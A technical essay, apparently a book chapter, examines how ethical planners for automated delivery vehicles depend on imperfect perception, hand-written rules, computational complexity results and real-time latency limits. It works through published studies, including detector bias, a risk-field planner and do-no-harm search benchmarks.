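In tests, published detectors miss some pedestrians more often than others. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12. Detection varied with the pedestrian's pose, and hiding the lower body reduced it more than hiding the head or upper body. This matters at a crossing, where a parked car hides the legs first. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight older detectors on four datasets. Children were missed significantly more often than adults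 in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and dataset, and the average difference in miss rate was 20.14 per cent.

A system can label an object correctly and still infer something false about it. *Context-aware motion planning crucial for future of automated driving* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, discusses a video of a Waymo vehicle behind a trailer carrying a tree. TNO explains that such vehicles learn to drive around trees because trees normally don't move. On this account, the vehicle correctly identified the tree but wrongly treated it as stationary. TNO is promoting a rival approach and was interpreting the video as an outsider, but the example shows why a planner needs more than object labels.

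### A learned layer and a symbolic layer

In the hybrid system that Gros and colleagues proposed in 2024, learned models process the camera, radar and lidar data. These models form a "sub-symbolic" layer, whose knowledge consists of numerical weights rather than readable statements. The layer classifies objects, combines the sensor data, locates the vehicle and predicts how other road users will move. A symbolic layer then plans the path and applies the ethical goal function.

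Gros and colleagues also want explicit goals to guide the learned layer. Developers who prioritise pedestrian safety could train it on recordings from school zones and crowded streets, then test whether the vehicle stops at crossings.

This division addresses much of the complaint about unstructured data, because the ethical planner never has to process an image. Any automated vehicle has to process sensor data, even one that goes from images to actions without explicit facts, so this work is not specific to ethical planning. It does take substantial computing power. NVIDIA's *DRIVE Hyperion*, a reference design for carmakers, has 14 exterior cameras, 9 radars, a lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Its two main chips can each perform up to 1,000 trillion simple operations a second, though they also do the planning.

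The layers are not fully separate, however. Gros and colleagues want the world model to be explicit, and that model includes predictions such as whether a pedestrian will step out, yet they assign movement prediction to the learned layer. If the vehicle hits someone because that layer predicted they would wait, an investigator would find the wrong prediction in the symbolic layer but not the reason for it.

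The symbolic layer can at least flag some predictions as unreliable. *A hybrid-AI approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions* (Paardekooper, Comi and colleagues, 2021) used a knowledge graph to monitor a learned model that predicted when other drivers would cut in. When a motorcycle appeared, the graph correctly indicated that the model couldn't predict reliably, because the model's training data contained no motorcycles. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a similar check for learned trajectory planners. These checks depend on a good description of the scene, so they probably wouldn't help if the perception system mistook the motorcycle for a car.

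### Ten rules and 309 simulated drives

Gros and colleagues' main example of a working model-based planner comes from van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots*. It works in four steps:

1. The perception system enters objects, lanes and their relations in a knowledge graph, for example that a certain car is on a certain lane.
2. The program calculates the probability of a collision with each object if the vehicle holds its course.
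3. Ten hand-written rules add what the sensors can't measure directly, namely whether it is acceptable to cross a lane marking and how risky each object is. If rules conflict, the one with the highest priority wins.
4. The planner turns these conclusions into a risk field, a kind of landscape with hills around dangerous objects and ridges along lane markings. It then looks for a path that balances risk, comfort and progress.

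Six of the rules are about lane markings.

| Priority | Situation | Acceptable to cross? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dashed line | yes |
| 0 | Solid line | no |
| 1 | Dashed line on the left of the lane | no |
| 2 | The same, with an object less than 20 metres ahead | yes |
| 3 | Dashed line on the left, with an oncoming vehicle less than 50 metres away | no |
| 4 | Dashed line, with a vulnerable road user crossing the road | no |

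With these rules, the vehicle overtakes a cardboard box but waits for a pedestrian. A "no" raises a ridge along the line, 1.5 high for a dashed line and 4 for a solid one, but the planner can still cross if every other path scores worse.

The other four rules set each object's risk to low, medium or high. The risk at a distance d to the side of an object is

A e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where A is the height of the hill and σ its width. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, medium risk gives A = 3 and σ = 2.3 metres, while high risk gives A = 4 and σ = 2.8 metres. Passing 2.5 metres to the side costs 1.7 at medium risk and 2.7 at high risk. One changed fact therefore makes the same path about 60 per cent more expensive.

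Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested the planner in four simulated use cases.

| Use case | Variations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the lane | 9 | no collisions |
| Object in the lane and oncoming traffic | 108 | 1 collision, 2 failures to arrive |
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 96 | no collisions |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 96 | no collisions |

In the collision, the vehicle began to overtake, detected oncoming traffic late, turned back and hit a cardboard box, which it dragged along. The 50-metre rule may have contributed, because two vehicles approaching each other at the simulation's top speeds of 10 and 11 metres a second close that distance in 2.4 seconds. In the runs that failed to arrive, the vehicle stopped so close to the object that the penalty for reversing could cancel out the benefit of getting past, and it stayed where it was.

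The planner is set to work in steps of 0.15 seconds and look 23 steps ahead, or 3.45 seconds. Van der Ploeg and colleagues claim their method can run in real time but report no computing times, so the 309 runs are weaker evidence of speed than Gros and colleagues suggest in their summary.

In the runs, the simulator gave the planner the objects directly, and "perfect sensors" located and classified them along with the lane markings, so the results are no evidence about images. The design partly allowed for real perception, since the collision calculation can account for measurement noise and the certainty of a classification rose as an object came closer or stayed in view longer.

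The planner also could not have handled the parked van at the crossing, because van der Ploeg and colleagues left hidden objects for future work. A follow-up, *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), adds possible hidden obstacles to the risk field, so the planner can account for someone who might be behind the van.

### What an eleventh rule would take

The rules about lane markings have exceptions for dashed lines but lack them for solid ones. TNO's article on the same line of work points out that a vehicle might have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting a person.

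To add this exception, an expert first has to notice that it is missing. She then has to express it in facts that the perception system can supply, choose a distance at which it applies and give it a priority. She also has to check it against the existing rules. The rule with priority 4 discourages crossing a *dashed* line when someone is crossing the road, so with the new rule, the vehicle could swerve across a solid line to avoid a pedestrian more readily than across a dashed one. She would have to rewrite the old rule as well, and then run the simulations again.

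The knowledge acquisition bottleneck arises because a few experts have to write, verify and update everything the system reasons with. Six rules form 15 pairs that might conflict, while the roughly 200 rules that nuTonomy's researchers expected to need for Massachusetts or Singapore form about 19,900. Many of those pairs could never apply to the same situation, and software can search for contradictions, but people still have to decide which rule should take priority.

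Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that nobody can write an explicit rule for every situation on the road. They don't think training examples solve the problem either, because collisions are too rare for any dataset to cover them all, and a system that copies good driving doesn't learn the reasons for it. They propose an ethical goal function for cases that the traffic rules don't settle. In the solid-line example, a planner that compared the harm of hitting a person with the risk of crossing the line would need no separate exception, although someone would still have to set the weights.

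Learned perception also needs expert knowledge, in the form of definitions and labels. *AutoExpert* (2025) studies how to label lidar data automatically from expert guidelines that define each class of object with descriptions and a few pictures. The guidelines for its two driving datasets define 18 and 25 classes. Its researchers had to relabel one of the datasets, PandaSet, partly because many of the marked boxes contained no object. Rößle and colleagues had independent reviewers check their 1.2 million labels in several rounds. This is a lot of work, but much of it needs less expertise than writing rules, and a network can often recognise a child in a pose that nobody labelled, whereas a hand-written rule covers only the cases that fit its wording.

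### One false alarm every ten seconds

Learned perception systems make mistakes, and an ethical planner acts on those mistakes as if they were facts. Suppose, for illustration, that the delivery vehicle's perception system checks for a child 10 times a second, and reports one in 1 per cent of the frames that contain no child and 95 per cent of the frames that do. When no child is present, it will raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. If the vehicle stopped for 15 seconds each time, it would hardly move.

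The engineers could require three alarms in a row before the planner receives the fact "child present". If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million, which means about one every 28 hours at 10 frames a second. But the chance of detecting a real child in all three frames is only 0.95³, or 86 per cent. The planner also receives the fact at least 0.2 seconds later, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.8 metres. As a compromise, the engineers could require two alarms out of three.

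| Alarms required | Time between false alarms | Chance of detecting a child in those frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10 seconds | 95% |
| 2 of 3 | about 8 minutes | 99.3% |
| 3 of 3 | about 28 hours | 86% |

Real errors are not independent, because their causes last longer than a frame. A poster of a child at a bus stop that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. Successive images may barely differ, especially when the vehicle is moving slowly, which is why the storage system in *AVS* deletes near-duplicates. Misses persist too, because the poses and hidden legs that caused trouble for Khoshkdahan and colleagues' detectors can easily last a second or more.

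Suppose the overall error rates stay the same, but each error has a 0.9 chance of recurring in the next frame. Three false alarms in a row then happen about every two minutes instead of every 28 hours. The chance of missing a visible child for a full second is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2 per cent, compared with about one in 10 trillion if errors were independent.

A sensor that fails for different reasons than the camera is more useful than extra frames from that camera. Lidar, for instance, can measure that a poster is flat, and Waymo relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited.

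When the perception system misses a child at a crossing, the ethical principle cannot protect the child, because the model contains the fact "crossing empty". The vehicle's records will show that it complied with the principle. Arkin's governor likewise cannot protect a civilian whom the drone has mistaken for a combatant.

Uneven detection errors can also defeat a principle of equal treatment. Suppose a pedestrian faces a collision risk of 0.001 if the vehicle detects them and slows down, and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the detector misses 5 per cent of adults and 25 per cent of children, an adult's risk is 0.00145 and a child's is 0.00325. The child's risk is more than twice the adult's, even if the goal function gives them equal weight.

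The number of alarms required is thus partly an ethical choice, because requiring more alarms reduces delays for passengers but increases the danger to children. Gros and colleagues assign technical skill to developers and ethics to regulators. But a developer who raised the requirement from two alarms to three could make the vehicle more dangerous without changing the goal function that the regulators had approved.

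One remedy is to give the planner a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a child is present in one frame in 1,000. After a single alarm, the probability that the child is real is

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

A 9 per cent chance that an object is a child is a good reason to slow down, even though a perception system that had to answer yes or no would usually be wrong if it said yes. Van der Ploeg and colleagues' rules allow for this by using probabilities. An object can count as high-risk if the system is more than 5 per cent certain that it is a vulnerable road user and the collision probability also exceeds 5 per cent. To count as low-risk, the object must be small and the system must be more than 80 per cent certain that it is artificial. The gap between the 5 and 80 per cent thresholds reflects a moral judgement about which mistake is worse, and people can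 read that judgement in the rules. The rules work only if the probabilities are accurate, and a planner that reasons over probabilities has more to compute.

### Intention, vulnerability and consent

Position is one of the easier facts to obtain, because a lidar measures it almost directly and an engineer can check the result with a tape measure. Ethical principles often depend on facts that are much harder to measure.

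In the Dutch goal function's non-critical scenarios, for example, psychological harm had a wider range of weights than any other attribute. A vehicle can estimate physical harm from speeds and masses, but no sensor can measure how much trauma a near miss will cause. The function also requires as input whether the victim was responsible for the danger or was forced into it, which may depend on events before the vehicle arrived.

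Intention is hard to infer because the same posture can have several meanings. A woman standing at the kerb may want to cross or may be waiting for a bus. Context helps, as when a ball rolling into the road makes it more likely that someone will run after it, an example Van der Ploeg gives in TNO's article. But the woman can change her mind, perhaps because the vehicle has slowed down, so even a correct reading of her intention may soon be wrong.

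Some signs of vulnerability are visible, but the systems have few examples to learn from. Rößle and colleagues tracked thousands of objects, including 758 ordinary pedestrians but only 5 people using wheelchairs or similar aids, none of them at night. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting road users, reports that detectors can miss wheelchairs because of their low height, or confuse them with small vehicles and fixed obstacles. People with canes and people with walkers have similar outlines. The field has no standard definition of these groups, so two datasets may use the same label for different kinds of people.

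Better cameras would not solve all of this. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses 8,883 judgements by people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or mobility scooters about whether they could get past obstructions shown in photographs of pavements. Among people using the same aid, at least 80 per cent agreed about a photograph in only 36 of the 260 combinations of aid and photograph. Cane users largely agreed about one obstacle that divided people in manual wheelchairs. If the delivery vehicle parks partly on the pavement, its camera can measure the remaining gap, but whether that gap is wide enough depends on who needs to pass.

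*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) proposes treating such contextual facts as probabilities. In one scenario, a car must choose between a route with two children and a route with three adults, one of whom may be a highly skilled doctor. Adding age, health or social role can change which route an ethical framework favours. But the system still has to obtain the probabilities, and camera images provide little evidence of anyone's profession. The formulas also require the probabilities of all contextual factors to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one factor can apply at a time, whereas it can be certain both that it is raining and that a pedestrian is nearby.

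Consent may be the hardest of these facts to sense. A home robot that offers to wash a patient may detect a nod, but the patient may be agreeing, being polite or responding to a misheard offer. Consent also depends on what the person understood and whether they felt free to refuse. A vehicle passing strangers at 50 kilometres an hour can't ask for their consent, but the robot can ask the patient, and a nurse can record the answer. The planner then doesn't have to infer consent from a camera image.

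Designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing principles that need fewer hidden facts. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model, for example, doesn't need anyone's age. At the crossing, the delivery vehicle could give every pedestrian as much time as someone with a walking frame needs. It would sometimes wait longer than necessary, but it would not have to infer who is frail.

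## Estimating how the computation grows

Once perception has turned the sensor data into facts, the planner's work depends on how many facts there are and how they can combine. Adding a second camera does not increase the number of possible states if the set of facts stays the same. A thermometer that produces one number a minute doubles the number of states if the vehicle uses it to determine whether the road may be icy.

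Suppose the vehicle records three yes-or-no facts about each of ten nearby road users: whether they are in the road, whether they are moving towards the vehicle's path, and whether they have seen the vehicle. Those 30 facts give 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion. Storing one eight-byte value per state would take 8.6 gigabytes. A computer that updated ten million states a second would need 107 seconds to update every state once, and solving an MDP usually takes many such passes. An eleventh road user would multiply the number of states by eight and lengthen each pass to more than 14 minutes.

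A planner can skip states that it can't reach from the present one, so these figures are upper limits.

### P, co-NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the problem's size, because the time in seconds depends on the machine. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n or n². For a plan of n actions, work that grows as n² quadruples when the plan's length doubles, while work that grows as 2ⁿ doubles with each added action.

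In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke illustrates the second kind of growth with a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good alone and awful together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients and one combination a second, this takes 34 years. Someone who could judge a billion combinations a second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. (The paper prints 37 billion years for the last figure, which is a slip.)

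A problem is in co-NP if anyone can quickly confirm a "no" answer once they have the right counterexample. One example is the question of whether a combination lock rejects every code. Trying one working code shows within seconds that the answer is no, but confirming a yes may require trying every code.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, with no limit on running time. The running time may still be exponential, because the computer can reuse the same memory to try many options one after another. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

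### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan against each of their six principles.

| Principle | What the program has to examine | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Each action in the plan, once | Polynomial (in P) |
| Do-no-harm | Every selection of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Every selection of the actions' effects | co-NP-complete |
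| Double effect | The same, plus four quick tests | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Every state that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every other plan that might avoid a harm | PSPACE-complete |

A deontological check is fast because the program only looks for an action with a negative value. The designers have already done the difficult work of assigning those values.

A plan fails the do-no-harm test if leaving out some of its actions would have prevented the harm. A program can confirm this for a given set of actions by simulating the plan without them, but to show that a plan passes, it has to rule out every such set. Lindner and colleagues prove that a fast method for checking all plans would also give a fast method for Boolean satisfiability, and none is known. That problem asks whether a list of conditions can all be made true by setting each of several variables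 to true or false. For the proof, they build a plan in which one action switches each variable to true, so that keeping or skipping the action sets the variable. The harm at the end is avoidable exactly when some setting satisfies every condition, so checking the plan also solves the satisfiability problem.

Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle are harder to check because the program has to consider other plans besides the one it is judging. The proof starts from any planning problem, such as delivering a set of parcels. It adds an easy action worth 1 point and another action that earns a second point only after the system has delivered all the parcels. A plan that just collects the easy point is permissible under utilitarianism exactly when no plan can deliver the parcels. A program that could always check this could also tell whether any given planning problem has a solution.

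This proof also weakens the case against ethical planners in particular, because deciding whether a plan exists in this kind of model is PSPACE-complete even without ethical principles. If a parcel company removed the ethical principle from its planner, the planning problem would still be in the same worst-case complexity class. However, two problems in the same class can differ enormously in running time.

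### The status of P versus NP

The three co-NP-complete checks have no fast method if P differs from NP, the class of problems in which a "yes" is quick to confirm once someone supplies a solution. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, but the question was still open at the end of November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026).

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations built only from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the field had regarded this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* points out that the result does not by itself settle P versus NP.

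A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm what designers of ethical planners already assume. A proof that P = NP would mean that fast methods exist for checking do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect, though according to Axios it might not supply a method fast enough to use. The utilitarian and Asimovian checks would probably stay hard either way because, as Stenseke notes, computer scientists believe PSPACE contains problems outside NP.

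### Four million versions of one plan

The do-no-harm test considers every combination of keeping or skipping the plan's actions, so a plan of n actions has 2ⁿ versions. A plan of 22 actions has 22 versions with one action missing and 231 with two missing, but 4,194,304 versions in all. A program that checked only versions with up to two actions missing would be fast, but it would approve a plan to open three gas taps when any one of them is enough to cause harm, because every version it checked would leave at least one tap open.

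Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, measured what this costs. The project, which Lindner and Mattmüller supervised, extended A*, a standard search method that always continues with the most promising unfinished plan. Benninger's version ranks unfinished plans by

f = g + ω × g_moral + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. The new term, g_moral, counts harms that the system could have avoided by skipping some of its earlier actions, and the weight ω pushes plans with such harms down the list. When the search reaches a goal, the program runs the full do-no-harm test on the finished plan.

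The test problems came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player steps or pushes a crate onto its square, and a railway track, where a train crashes if a crate is on the track at a set time. Some versions of the program assessed every unfinished plan for avoidable harm, while another tested only plans that had reached the goal. The table gives search times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

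| Problem | Steps, ignoring ethics | Steps, causing no harm | Search ignoring ethics | Full check of every unfinished plan | Check of finished plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: crate may block the train | 8 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.429 | 0.010 |
| 2: cat, unavoidable crash | 7 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.767 | 0.040 |
| 3: cat, long detour | 5 | 22 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 0.629 |
| 4: as 3, with an unavoidable crash | 5 | 22 | 0.003 | over 3,600 | 808.73 |

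Problems 3 and 4 have the same map and solution length, but the running time in the last column rises from 0.6 seconds to over 13 minutes. In problem 3, the permissible plan ends with no harm, so the program has nothing to investigate. In problem 4, a train crashes at the first step whatever the player does. The final state therefore contains a harm, and the program has to simulate all 4,194,304 versions of the plan to establish that none would have prevented it. It had rejected 5,618 earlier plans quickly because they killed the cat, and the first version it tries is the empty plan, in which the player does nothing and the cat lives.

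The program therefore spends most of its time showing that a plan is not to blame for a harm. A delivery vehicle would have the same problem if it passed a cyclist injured in an accident that someone else had caused, because the injured cyclist would be in the final state of every plan.

The 13 minutes amount to at most 0.2 milliseconds per simulated version, which is not slow. Three more steps would multiply the time by eight, to about 1.8 hours. Computers have improved since 2018, but even one a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more steps in the same time. Checking unfinished plans as well requires even more simulation. Benninger calculates that even a search that never took a wrong turn would have to simulate 8,388,606 versions to reach a 22-step solution.

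Ordinary methods for guiding a search didn't help much either. The estimate h didn't account for ethics, so it still favoured running over the cat as a short cut, and in problems 3 and 4 the program rejected slightly more plans with a sophisticated estimate than with none.

The benchmark's description of the puzzle is also flawed. Its actions name specific squares, as in "move right from square A to square B". If the program skips one move, the player is on the wrong square for the next, so the program skips that too. It may therefore miss that a small change would have prevented the harm, and approve a plan that it should reject. Benninger wrote a corrected description with more general actions such as "move right". But translating one small example into the planner's internal format then took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, and the harder problems would have taken hours, so the benchmark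 used the flawed description. Its times are therefore for a somewhat easier test than the one Lindner and colleagues defined.

### A policy for every observation

In Sokoban, the player always knows where everything is and what each action will do. A vehicle that can't see behind a parked van doesn't, so it needs a policy that responds to what its sensors detect as it drives.

Suppose the vehicle can keep speed, slow down or stop, and after each step its perception system reports either "someone visible" or "nobody visible". A three-step policy specifies one action for the start, one for each of the two reports after the first step, and one for each of the four pairs of reports after the second. That is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices with three options each, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. A five-step policy needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices.

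| Steps | Fixed plans | Policies that respond to two observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 81 | about 14 million |
| 5 | 243 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |

A computer that evaluated a billion policies a second would take about a week to get through every five-step policy and 36 trillion years to get through every six-step policy.

Real planning programs avoid checking every policy one at a time. If the vehicle always knows its state, as in an MDP, the program can work backwards from the last step and needs to find only one best action per state and step, however the vehicle got there. The number of states is then the main difficulty. In a POMDP, the program has to work with belief states instead. The belief state of Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor robot can be written as four probabilities, but a vehicle among ten road users with three uncertain yes-or-no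 facts each would need 1.07 billion, unless its designers found a more compact description.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* reports that finding the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It also reports that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no program can solve every case, even with unlimited time. The second result matters less for a delivery vehicle because its trips end.

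### Why an image can't be an entry in the table

The calculation above allowed two observations. If the only question is whether a child is at the crossing, and perception has the error rates assumed earlier, the POMDP's table of observation probabilities is tiny.

| | "Child" reported | "No child" reported |
|---|---|---|
| Child present | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| No child present | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the designers skipped perception and made the camera image itself the observation, the table would need a column for every possible image. Each of the 6.2 million numbers in an image can take 256 values, so there are 256 to the power of 6.2 million possible images, a number with about 15 million digits. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

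Engineers couldn't estimate the probabilities by counting, either. Two photographs of a street almost never have identical pixel values, so each image in their records would appear only once. The table would have no useful probability for the next image from the camera, because that image would be new. The policy would fail on new images too, since it has to specify an action for each observation.

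A planner built on such a table therefore can't use raw images on any computer. The critics are right that unstructured data is a problem, but it makes this kind of planner unworkable, not just inefficient. The planner needs either a perception component that processes the images first or a learned model that calculates the probabilities without a table.

### Three days for one moment in the street

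Small problems with uncertain outcomes can be quick to solve. Kolker and colleagues timed their planner on a longer version of the insulin case, in which Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away and he makes a decision every ten minutes. He can wait, or go to Carla's house, where he can search for the insulin, leave money, take the insulin or turn back. He may be caught on the way.

The planner first finds the policies that are not dominated, meaning that no other policy is at least as good according to every moral theory and better according to at least one. It then checks, for each way a policy could turn out, whether someone looking back could fairly object. An objection counts if another policy turned out better and there was good reason beforehand to expect that it would. The planner picks the policy with the lowest total probability of such objections. When Hal's life and Carla's had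 equal priority, it chose to take the insulin, and when Carla's life came first, it chose to wait at home.

The case has 286 combinations of state and time. On a 2020 laptop, the planner took between 52 and 77 milliseconds, depending on which theories it considered. Adding an absolute ban on stealing to the two theories about Hal's and Carla's welfare raised the time from 52 to 70 milliseconds. The search method can skip parts of the problem that look unpromising, but here it examined 243 of the 286 combinations.

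At 77 milliseconds, each combination takes about 0.27 milliseconds. A single time step in the street with ten road users would take more than three days even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of combinations. It would grow faster, because a state may have several undominated policies, and the planner has to combine those of every state that an action might lead to. If an action has ten possible results, and each has two undominated continuations, the planner has to assess 1,024 combinations. A policy can also have an exponential number of possible histories, and the second stage compares histories across policies. Kolker and colleagues expect both time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the present version for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A home robot deciding whether to override a patient's wishes would fit that description better than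 a vehicle in traffic.

### Worst cases and ordinary streets

The complexity classes describe the hardest cases of a problem, which a delivery vehicle may never meet. The classes also describe growth, so they matter little when a problem stays small. Stenseke gives the example of an agent with four possible actions, which it can combine in 15 ways, or 64 if the order matters. Membership in P also guarantees little in practice, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 2.

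At the speed of Benninger's program, the do-no-harm test, for example, would take about 0.2 seconds to check all 1,024 versions of a ten-step plan. This would be too slow for a decision about braking, but the delay would hardly matter before the vehicle leaves the depot. If the plan ends without harm, as most deliveries do, the program doesn't have to check any versions.

A simple structure can reduce the computation even more than a small size. Stenseke analyses the task of calculating the probability of an event from a network of causes, such as the probability that a trolley will hit someone given that it is raining and the operators are under stress. For arbitrary networks, both calculating this probability and finding a good approximation are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). But if the facts form a chain, with each depending directly only on the one before, the work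 grows with n × v², where n is the number of facts and v is the number of values each can take. For 30 yes-or-no facts, that is about 120 steps, compared with a billion combinations.

The connections between road users on a street don't form a chain, but designers can leave out weak ones, such as the influence of a pedestrian on one corner on a cyclist at the far end of the road. They risk leaving out one that matters. If two children are playing together and the model treats them as independent, the vehicle will drive less cautiously once the first has crossed, even though the second is probably about to follow.

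The ethical part of the computation may also be small compared with the rest. Stenseke and Balkenius suggest in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that the running time of the ethical decision may be insignificant in a self-driving car with specialised sensors and extensive training. The Munich trajectory planner supports this, since calculating its ethical cost was a tiny part of the extra computation. But that planner compares only a limited sample of paths over two seconds, which avoids the hard problem of finding the best of all possible sequences of actions.

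### Four counts for one theory

Researchers also disagree about how hard ethics is to compute. Stenseke and Balkenius contrast Reynolds's 2005 finding that both consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case with later work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that deontology is easy to compute and utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

These estimates depend heavily on what each analysis takes as given. Lindner and colleagues' deontological test takes a finished list of good and bad actions as input. An agent that had only the rule "do not harm others" would have to predict the effects of its actions to work out which ones are harmful. Stenseke points out that a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply, provided that the agent can recognise X and that Y is right in every instance of X. Meeting those conditions requires perception and knowledge,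 which add to the computation.

The same is true of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Stenseke imagines an agent that can query the value of any outcome, and then varies the options the agent must choose between. With ten available actions, each usable once, the number of queries is as follows.

| The agent chooses | Outcomes to compare |
|---|---|
| One action | 10 |
| One or two actions, in any order | 55 |
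| Any set of actions | 1,023 |
| Any set of actions, where order matters | 9,864,100 |

The moral theory is the same in all four rows, so a statement such as "utilitarianism is intractable" means little without a description of the agent's options and what it already knows.

A small experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius shows how rules can save computation. They ran simple programs through 300 decisions in ten simulated situations, where each available action had a fixed value between −40 and 40 that the program could discover only by trying it. One program compared all the known values every time a situation came up. Another compared them once, then stored the best action as a rule. Both ended up making the best choices, but the program with rules used about a twentieth of the steps. A vehicle that meets the same crossing every day might save computation in the same way, although it can't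 safely discover the values by trying every action around pedestrians. Stored rules also help only when the new situation is the same as the old one.

### Learned systems and people

These limits also apply to a neural network, because it runs on the same kind of computer as a planner. A network that always gave the right do-no-harm verdict, quickly and for plans of any length, would be the fast puzzle solver that nobody has found. Both networks and explicit planners can answer quickly if they are allowed to be wrong some of the time.

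Learning has a growth problem of its own. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* gives a standard formula for the number of training examples a learner needs:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the error rate we will accept, δ is the chance that training fails to reach it, and |H| is the number of rules the learner can choose between. Suppose the delivery vehicle has to learn whether to stop or go for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are about a million combinations, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 73 million examples. With 30 facts, it gives about 74 billion. The number of examples grows exponentially with the number of facts, as the number of planner states does.

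In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than this because they don't treat every rule as equally likely. Their design and training favour similar responses to similar scenes. Stenseke acknowledges that theory does not yet explain why this works as well as it does. It relies on the assumption that scenes that look alike call for similar responses, which fails when a scene looks familiar but isn't, like the tree on the trailer. A designer who treats two road users as independent also makes an assumption about the world, but an engineer can find that assumption written in the model.

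Stenseke concludes that no machine can find the exact best answer to every ethical problem these theories pose. That follows from the results, but nobody holds people to that standard. Human drivers don't compare millions of sequences of actions before they brake. They couldn't if the mind is a kind of computer, though Stenseke treats this inference as speculative. He suggests that a moral theory should require an agent to do only what it could work out with the time, memory and knowledge it has. Courts already apply a similar standard when they ask whether a driver took reasonable care. A regulator could likewise set a limit on the delivery vehicle's risk without requiring proof that no better plan existed.

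## Fitting the decision into the time available

Even a good plan is useless if the planner finishes it after the vehicle has reached the crossing. At 30 kilometres an hour, the delivery vehicle covers 0.83 metres in 100 milliseconds, a common length for one planning cycle. Perception takes up part of that time, so the planner has less than the full cycle to reach a decision.

### Where the milliseconds go

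*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports how long a full-size automated car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, took to reach a driving decision after sensor data arrived. The figures exclude the time that the sensors and brakes need.

| Stage | Average time | Part spent passing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 ms | 76 ms |
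| Finding the car's own position | 31 ms | 12 ms |
| Perception | 281 ms | 169 ms |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms |
| Total | 522 ms | 369 ms |

At 30 kilometres an hour, a car travels 4.3 metres during a delay of 522 milliseconds. In the slowest 1 per cent of cases, the delay was at least 1,037 milliseconds, in which the car travels 8.6 metres. The car can still make decisions more than twice a second, because perception can start on a new scan while the planner works on the last one. But each decision is based on an old scan, and in half a second a pedestrian walks about 0.7 metres, which is enough to step off the kerb.

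The planner's computation took only about 7 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from separate programs converting and copying data for one another. He and Shi installed a faster message system for one stage, and estimated that using it everywhere would cut the average delay to 290 milliseconds. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) changed only the order in which a computer runs its tasks. In a simulated Autoware benchmark, this cut the worst delay between the lidar and the collision estimator by 63 per cent, to under 25 milliseconds. Engineers should try improvements like these first because they require no ethical compromise.

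The split between sensing and planning time differs between machines. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) reports a median of 176 milliseconds from laser scan to movement command on a real four-legged robot. The robot's route planner accounted for about 29 milliseconds of that, and the laser scanner's driver software for 84.

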